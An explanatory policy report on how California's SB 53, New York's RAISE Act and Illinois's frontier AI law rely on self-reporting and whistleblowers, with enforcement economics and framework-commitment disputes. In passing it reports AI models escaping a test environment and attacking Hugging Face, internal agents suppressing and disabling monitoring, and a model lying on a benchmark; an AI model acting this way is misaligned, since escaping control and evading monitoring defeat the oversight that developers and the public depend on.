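# Self-reporting and whistleblower channels as enforcement mechanisms in frontier AI transparency laws

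## The three state laws and what they require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The laws require the companies that build these models to publish safety plans, send a state agency summaries of certain risks, and report serious incidents. No state inspector routinely checks these statements. Enforcement therefore depends on companies disclosing their own risks and failures (self-reporting) and on employees coming forward when their employer's account is untrue (whistleblowing).

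The laws apply to what lawmakers call frontier models, which are very large foundation models, or general-purpose systems trained on broad data that can perform many different tasks. The developer of a frontier model knows things about it that outsiders do not, because the company trains it on computers it controls, tests it before release, and may use it internally without ever releasing it. Outsiders see only the finished product and whatever test results the company publishes. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released one of the two, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so the public could not examine it.

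### From a vetoed bill to three statutes

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required safety procedures before training began, a yearly third-party audit, the ability to shut a model down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the following year, he accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences but rejected "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

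Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They took no side on any particular bill and based their principles on "trust but verify". Within weeks, Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, announced amendments that built the report's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

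Legislators removed much of the verification from SB 53 before it became law. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes they made to meet opponents' objections. They cut independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of models in internal use. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch". Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would bind, supported it, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

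New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened in much the same way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be rewritten. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite copies most of its definitions and publication duties from California, often word for word. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed this as a departure from the patchwork of conflicting state rules that some had feared. The rewrite also omits the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts,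 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The third law, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he told reporters that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had so far been unwilling.

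### Which companies the laws cover

All three statutes set thresholds for computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer that first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027.

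Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model they release, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

California keeps no public list of the companies that qualify. The Brookings article *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at about five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model meets the computing threshold. That claim and the list cannot both be right, because revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset above the threshold, and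 it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. xAI therefore belongs on the list too. Its own revenue hardly matters, because the revenue test counts companies under common control, which would include SpaceX.

Some sources still give lower counts. The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says the thresholds cover only three models, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. That estimate may have been fair when SB 53 was new, but more models exceed a fixed computing threshold every year.

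These are all outsiders' estimates. Only the developer knows how much computing went into a model, so a company near the threshold in effect decides for itself whether the law applies. The California Legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and to favour ones that parties other than the developer can verify. It also acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks that the present thresholds miss. New York and Illinois address part of the problem through registration. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, and each state will publish a list of those that have filed, which will omit any company that wrongly believes it is exempt.

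### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The safety plans and risk summaries do not deal with every harm an AI model might do. They deal with catastrophic risk, which the three statutes define in the same terms: a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

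- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both the scale and the conduct requirements, which excludes many harms. If a model gave bad medical advice to thousands of people and a hundred of them died one at a time, the risk would not be catastrophic in the statutory sense, because there would be no single incident and no listed conduct. An autonomous attack on another company's servers is listed conduct, but the risk of one qualifies only if it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The loss of intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the victim's share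 price does not.

Catastrophic risk also excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and the risk from lawful federal government activity. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software counts only if the model contributed materially.

### The laws side by side

The table follows the final text of each statute: SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the rewritten RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It refers repeatedly to three documents. The *frontier AI framework* is the company's published plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The *transparency report* accompanies each new or substantially modified model. The *internal-use risk summary* covers catastrophic risk from the company's own use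 of its models, and the company shares it only with the state. A *critical safety incident* is any of four listed kinds of event, most of which involve actual harm.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones; no express territorial limit | The same two classes, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt | The same two classes |
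| **What the company publishes** | Transparency report (all); frontier AI framework (large only) | Same as California | Same as California, with the framework from 2028; also a yearly audit summary and redacted audit report from 2028 (large only) |
| **What it files confidentially** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days (all); internal-use risk summary, normally quarterly (large only) | Same filings, but incidents within 72 hours | Same filings, but incidents within 72 hours |
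| **Who receives the filings** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| **Public register of large developers** | None | Yes; renewal every two years | Yes; yearly renewal |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney General | Attorney General; DFS office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency agency for registration |
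| **Maximum penalty (large only)** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Same as New York |
| **Date of effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Many published summaries give other figures because they describe earlier versions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 carried penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it defined a large developer by computing power instead of revenue. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum fine of $10 million for repeated violations, which matches a draft of SB 53 but not the enacted law.

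The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review notes that many of its substantive duties begin in 2028. The later date applies to the framework and the audit. The statute sets no later start date for transparency reports, incident reports or internal-use risk summaries, so those duties apply from January 2027.

Each state's agency can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal standard would then satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of each report. In Illinois, following a designated federal standard would satisfy the whole Act, but only a standard that includes equivalent independent audits can qualify.

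### How a state can learn of a breach

A large frontier developer that publishes a framework, ignores it, and tells the public that it is complying breaks the law in all three states once their framework duties are in force. A state can learn of the violation from the company itself, from an insider, or from an outsider who investigates.

Nearly everything in the table depends on the company, but even an incomplete disclosure can be enough to start a case, as happened with the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News traces the suit to the incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its models had escaped the test environment, and he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every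 major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has been open about its own. In August the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Whistleblowers matter most when the company stays silent or gives a false account. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a serious danger. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, so employees there must rely on whatever protection other laws give.

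The laws provide least for oversight from outside the company. In all three states, any member of the public may report a critical safety incident, but the agencies must review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the others. Members of the public can also report only what is visible outside the company. None of the statutes expressly empowers an agency to enter a developer's premises or run its own tests on a model. The closest provision to an outside inspection is Illinois's annual audit, which starts in 2028 and which the developer commissions and pays for.

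## Why the laws rely on reports instead of inspection

Legislators cut outside audits from the California and New York laws partly because of industry opposition. But there is also a principled case for starting with reports, and some of the laws' critics accept much of it. The main dispute is whether reports still work when a company has something to hide.

### The case for starting with reports

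According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, frontier laboratories hold the most complete information about what their models can do and what risks they pose. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, estimates that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A state that wanted to test models itself would have to recruit from the same small pool of people and find the computing power, so it is quicker to require companies to report what they already know.

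Detailed rules would also go out of date. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In June 2025, the California Report said that models could not yet carry out multi-day programming or research projects on their own. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, described models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If California had written a list of mandatory tests in 2025, it would probably have had to keep revising it. A rule that requires companies to explain how they test for catastrophic risk goes out of date more slowly, because each company has to keep its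 own explanation current.

Singer and colleagues also see the reports as a way out of what they call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Reporting lets a state act early without fixing the details, then use the evidence it collects about risks and incidents to write better law. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for advanced AI, treats reporting duties as a way for governments to learn how to collect, analyse and share information about frontier systems securely. They would need that skill under almost any later regime, including one with inspectors.

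A small agency can read reports long before it can test models. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that federal officials had begun vetting models before release without a safety standard and with very few people who had worked on frontier AI. Because nobody could tell a developer how to win approval, he wrote, officials would refuse every request. He had already argued against a licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, because the risks are too varied for one agency, industry and its opponents would both put pressure on it, and it would concentrate too much power. Ball's employer has an obvious interest in the matter, and a state need not repeat federal mistakes, but the shortage of qualified staff is real.

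Finally, a published promise gives the state something to enforce. The state can enforce a voluntary safety policy only through general law on deception, whereas SB 53 makes a large frontier developer legally answerable for following its own framework. General law can still cover safety promises. In the suit over the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He could not have made that allegation against a company that had made no such promises, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to make them.

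These defences come from a fairly small group of people. Scott Singer was the lead writer of *Trust but Verify* and a lead writer of the California Report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and contributed to the Carnegie study, has since moved to Anthropic, and another contributor has moved to Cal OES, the agency that receives California's reports. The two studies should therefore not count as independent support for the same design, though these ties do not make their arguments wrong.

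### What the critics say is missing

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the main objections. The group called the law a good first step for transparency but criticized proposals to copy it nationally. Its first objection is that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the group expects it to reach only fairly egregious cases.

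Critics of the law can cite the California Report, on which the law drew. The report used the history of tobacco and oil to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient". In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements stressing doubt about the link between smoking and disease while their own research was confirming it. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both industries the people with the best evidence had the strongest motive to misrepresent it, and the report concluded that someone independent must verify companies' claims. California's legislature adopted the report's advice on reporting but not on independent verification.

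The historical cases don't fully support the critics' argument. Neither industry was under a duty like SB 53's when it misled the public, so the cases support compulsory disclosure at least as well as they support inspection. The California Report also expressly declined to assume that AI companies have the same motives. Still, a company willing to mislead the public might also mislead an agency that never checks its reports.

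Singer and colleagues answer that the approach does include verification, since it gives government bodies the power to test industry's claims. That describes the theory better than the statutes, which give agencies no express power to inspect. They partly concede this when they write that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

A second complaint is that companies write their own frameworks and so set their own standards. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 allows a company to announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. Even if a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, the law does not require it to reduce that risk.

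Defenders reply that such a company would have to say so in public, where customers, researchers and legislators could compare it with its rivals. That reply has some force for the published framework but none for the internal-use risk summary, which only the state sees. Making promises enforceable also gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company skipped a specific test it promised before every release than that its testing was not "appropriate".

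Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version required reasonable safeguards and forbade releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, but Governor Hochul's rewrite followed California instead. The group also wants a federal agency that can set formal standards, starting from the best practices companies already follow. Ball's account of federal vetting shows what can go wrong when officials block releases before anyone has written a standard, but it doesn't rule out that an adequately staffed agency could write one. The two sides disagree more about timing than about whether formal standards will eventually be needed.

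They differ more sharply over who should do the checking. Ball thinks private firms can do much of the work of verifying safety claims. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, accepts that government might gradually hand testing to private assurers, but only to ones the government has approved, and insists that government keep the authority to act when they fail. Hatheway points out that drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration and do not simply judge their own risks. The comparison supports her case, but it also shows that a strict regulator can rely on evidence a company produces, provided that someone other than the company sets the rules for producing it.

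The hardest objection to answer is that silence looks the same as safety. A missing quarterly summary is visible, because the agency knows when to expect it. A missing incident report leaves no gap in the file. If a developer reports no incidents, perhaps there were none. Perhaps the company failed to notice one, or decided that an event fell outside the legal definition, or hid it. Events in 2026 make each of these explanations plausible:

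- **Failure to notice.** The Attorney General's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that AI agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported.
- **A narrow reading of the duty.** OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of code for the Ruby programming language, under the European Union's similar reporting rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the rule may be part of the reason.
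- **Withholding.** According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The last figures are allegations about public disclosure. The gap does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, because SB 53's incident reports go to the state in confidence and cover only certain events. But it suggests how much an outsider can miss by relying on what a company chooses to publish.

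Defenders can fairly respond that the laws do not depend on goodwill, because a company that hides an incident risks a penalty and a scandal, and its own employees may expose it. Whether those risks are large enough to make it report is a question in the economics of law enforcement.

### When a company gains by reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the model that most later work on self-reporting builds on. An authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on anyone it finds to have done harm. Those who confess receive a smaller but certain sanction *r*. A person who cares only about the expected sanction confesses if and only if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

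Suppose a state oversees 100 firms, examines 20 of them at random and fines each violator it finds $10 million. A violator then pays $2 million on average. If the state offers a fixed fine of $2 million to anyone who confesses, violators have no reason to stay quiet, and breaking the law is no more attractive than before. If ten firms confess, the state no longer has to examine them. It can get the same deterrence by examining 20% of the other 90, which is 18 firms instead of 20.

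The saving depends on the state continuing to examine firms that do not confess. If it stopped, firms would expect no penalty for silence and would stop confessing. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best scheme always includes some examination. When they extend the model to harms of different sizes, the authority should most often examine those who report no harm and should not examine those who admit to the worst. The state AI laws come close to the reverse, because they require agencies to review the incident reports that developers file but do not direct them to examine developers that file none.

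The reports are still worth reviewing because early notice can help limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention this in a footnote about harms like toxic spills, and it also applies to an AI model loose on another company's servers. However, their model does not support replacing checks entirely with reports.

It also qualifies the claim that reporting is cheap to run. The authority saves the cost of examining violators who confess, but it has to process every confession, including those from violators it would never have caught. Where the chance of detection is very low, processing the reports can cost more than the examinations they replace. Reports also save little where enforcement requires constant monitoring. Police need about as many officers at the roadside even if some speeding drivers confess, and the same would be largely true of a state that stationed inspectors inside laboratories.

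Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people don't report their own violations in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or not know that they have broken a rule, and some may know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. They thought the discount was often too small to give people much incentive to report. All three reasons may apply to frontier developers.

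### A worked example

In Kaplow and Shavell's model the authority chooses the price of confessing. The AI laws charge nothing for reporting an incident, but a report can still cost the company a great deal if it leads to an investigation, a lawsuit or a delayed product. Call that cost *R*. If the company stays silent, the state finds out anyway with probability *p*. The company then pays a fine *F* and suffers further damage *D* from the exposed concealment, such as lost customers and larger legal claims. A company that weighs only these costs reports when

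*R* ≤ *p*(*F* + *D*).

The amounts below are illustrative except the fine, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose reporting costs $20 million and the fine is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53.

If exposure brings no further damage, *D* is zero and no value of *p* is high enough, because even a company certain to be caught would rather pay $1 million than $20 million. If exposure does the same damage as a report would have, *D* is $20 million and *p* must reach about 95% (20 ÷ 21). If concealment turns an embarrassing incident into a scandal and *D* is $100 million, *p* need only reach about 20% (20 ÷ 101).

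The fine hardly affects any of these results. With *p* at 0.20 and no other damage, it would have to be $100 million to give the company enough reason to report. At present fine levels, the laws rely much more on the company's fear of scandal. That fear will vary between companies, and it may weaken if the public gets used to reports of AI incidents. The condition is also harder to meet for a worse incident. If reporting would cost $200 million, then at the same *p* the fine and the scandal together would have to cost $1 billion.

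A state can also encourage reporting by making reports less damaging to the companies that file them. Confidential filing does this because a company can warn the state without alerting its customers. The suit against OpenAI could discourage reporting if other developers conclude that disclosing an incident leads to a lawsuit, or it could encourage fuller reports if they conclude that disclosing only part of the record makes the lawsuit worse.

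### How employees raise the chance of discovery

An attack on another company leaves a victim who can complain. When a model escapes its test environment but harms nobody outside, the people most likely to tell the state are the developer's own staff. Suppose *n* employees know about an incident and each would report it with an independent probability of 1%. The chance that at least one does so is

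*p* = 1 − 0.99^*n*.

The table applies this to a case where reporting an incident costs $20 million and concealing it costs $101 million, including the fine, if the concealment is exposed. It assumes that the state has no other source of information and that a single tip is enough to uncover the incident.

| Employees who know | Chance that at least one reports | Expected cost of silence | Does the company gain by reporting? |
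|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $5 million | No |
| 22 | 20% | $20 million | Yes, just |
| 30 | 26% | $26 million | Yes |
| 100 | 63% | $64 million | Yes |

Whistleblower channels encourage companies to report their own problems, because an employee might report them otherwise. The channels have this effect even in years when no tips arrive, so a count of tips will understate what they achieve.

The result depends on how safe employees feel. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of exposure with 30 informed employees falls from 26% to 14%. The expected cost of silence drops to about $14 million, and the company stays silent. Protection against retaliation could therefore change the company's decision as well as the employee's. New York's law offers no such protection, although a company that must report the same incident in California still faces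 the risk of a tip there. SB 53 protects only employees with certain safety duties, so some of the 30 may not be covered.

Angelucci and Han, who model corporate crime in companies whose employees may report it, observe that employee reporting schemes are rare and have no systematic approach to how to set the company's penalty when an employee reports. A company has a reason to report first if doing so earns it credit that it would lose once an employee has gone to the state, but not if it would get no credit either way.

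The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Colleagues have the same manager, hold stock in the same company and share a view of how serious an incident was, so they are likely to speak up or stay silent together. Suppose that in one incident out of ten the staff are alarmed and each has a 10% chance of reporting, while in the other nine nobody would report. The average is still 1% per person, but with 30 informed employees the chance of at least one report drops from 26% to just under 10%, well below the 20% the company would need to fear. People may also hold back because they expect someone else to report, so that each person's chance of reporting falls as the group grows.

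Management also has some control over *n*, the number of people who know about an incident. A company that restricts the news to five people has a legitimate security reason, but it also lowers the chance of a tip to about 5%. If monitoring fails and nobody at the company notices the incident, *n* is zero. However good the whistleblower protection is, the state will then learn of the incident only if a victim or an outside investigator finds it.

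## Publishing safety plans and risk reports

Most of what a large frontier developer must disclose is routine and unrelated to any incident. The rules below are California's, which New York and Illinois largely copied.

### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework on its website and to describe in it how the company "approaches" ten things:

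1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
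6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

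The weak verb "approaches" leaves companies free to set their own standards. On third parties, for example, a company could promise that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, or it could merely reserve the right to ask for advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, contains the weaker kind of provision: OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". A framework with a sentence like that under all ten headings would be empty, but the Attorney General would struggle to show that the company had failed to publish a framework, and would find it almost impossible to catch the company breaking it.

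OpenAI's document sets out tiers of dangerous capability and commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide which tier a model has reached.

Frameworks are public, but a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

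### The yearly review and the 30-day notice

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially modifies the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On its face, this lets a company weaken a commitment and release a model before announcing the change. The statute does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

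A justification also need not list what changed. An empty one might explain that the company had updated its framework to reflect advances in the science, which could be true of almost any revision. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much such accounts leave out by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety policies. If a revision makes *M* material changes, of which the company's account omits *S* altogether and mentions another *P* only vaguely, then

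strict silent rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*, and lenient silent rate = *S* / *M*.

Companies left 64% of changes unannounced on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and on the strict measure companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Most of the documents are voluntary policies, and companies had no legal duty to explain changes to them.

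Developers can show what changed with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision. Anthropic did this for one revision of its voluntary policy, and the markup showed all five material changes. A reader relying only on Anthropic's other notes would have missed two of them on the strict measure. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of changes as well as a justification. Readers also need access to the old versions. Anthropic has published a changelog for the four versions of its SB 53 framework, but it withdrew the first three texts, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

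### The transparency report

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. The redaction rules are the same as for the framework.

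"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use or modification, but sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer therefore never has to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps inside the company, however capable.

Customers, researchers and journalists can read the report, but SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to read it. A large developer could fill the catastrophic-risk part in three sentences, saying that it assessed the model under its framework and found the risk acceptable, that no third party took part, and that it followed the framework in all other respects. Readers would learn very little about the model, but the company would be committed to three factual claims, including a public admission that no third party took part.

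### The internal-use risk summary

Models that a large developer never releases appear only in the summary it sends to Cal OES. The summary is due quarterly unless the developer tells the agency in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The statute requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use but does not list what the summary must contain. A developer that made no assessment in a given quarter might argue that it had nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses this risk, and it must follow that framework.

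Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The redaction rules apply to published documents, but a company writing a summary can leave information out. It could write an uninformative summary, such as one line reporting that it had reviewed its internal use and found no material catastrophic risk. The statute requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries.

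### The two duties that give the documents force

A large frontier developer's first duty is to follow its own framework. Failing to do so is illegal, even if nobody is hurt and the company never lied about it.

The second is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large developer's statements about following its framework. The ban extends beyond the required documents to interviews, blog posts and the confidential summaries. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the late amendments. A sincere but careless claim is not exempt, because it is not reasonable. The exception applies only to statements,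 so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still breach that framework.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release. If it skips the test and keeps quiet, it violates the compliance duty. If it also states in its transparency report that it took every step in the framework, it has probably also violated the duty not to make false statements. Employees may be the only people who know that the company skipped the test.

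### Checking a promise against a release

Published documents alone can sometimes raise a serious question about whether a developer followed its framework. An outsider can find a safeguard that the framework requires under a certain condition, check whether the developer acknowledged in its release report that the model met that condition, and then look for the safeguard. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, made this comparison in February 2026 for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

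OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated "High" in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The misalignment safeguards are in addition to security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers.

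OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model classed that way, because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The introduction states that this classification activates "the associated safeguards". Later in the card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company shows that its protections are sufficient. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53.

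OpenAI denied the claim, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. Proxy tests and the judgment of OpenAI's own experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for it.

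The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that the argument belongs in a Safeguards Report and is not a reason to skip one. OpenAI can point out, however, that the framework also calls for a misalignment report under the heading of long-range autonomy. The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* took the stricter view before the dispute began, treating cyber capability as the trigger. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

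The Midas Project has the stronger argument based on the text, though the drafting is loose enough that a court might disagree. The documents don't establish whether OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale" or whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The whole allegation also depended on OpenAI's candour about its monitoring, and the Midas Project would have had much less evidence if the system card had been vaguer.

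The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no finding about the release has become public. California's November suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Numerical commitments are easier to check, but companies can still dispute when they apply. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

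### The incentive to promise less

A company can avoid disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex by making no specific commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its own approach. The new framework's second cyber tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of High capability almost word for word, but it doesn't require any particular safeguard when a model reaches that tier, and it omits the commitment at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It is unknown whether the dispute had anything to do with the omission.

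In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it has risk tiers but no binding mitigations. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

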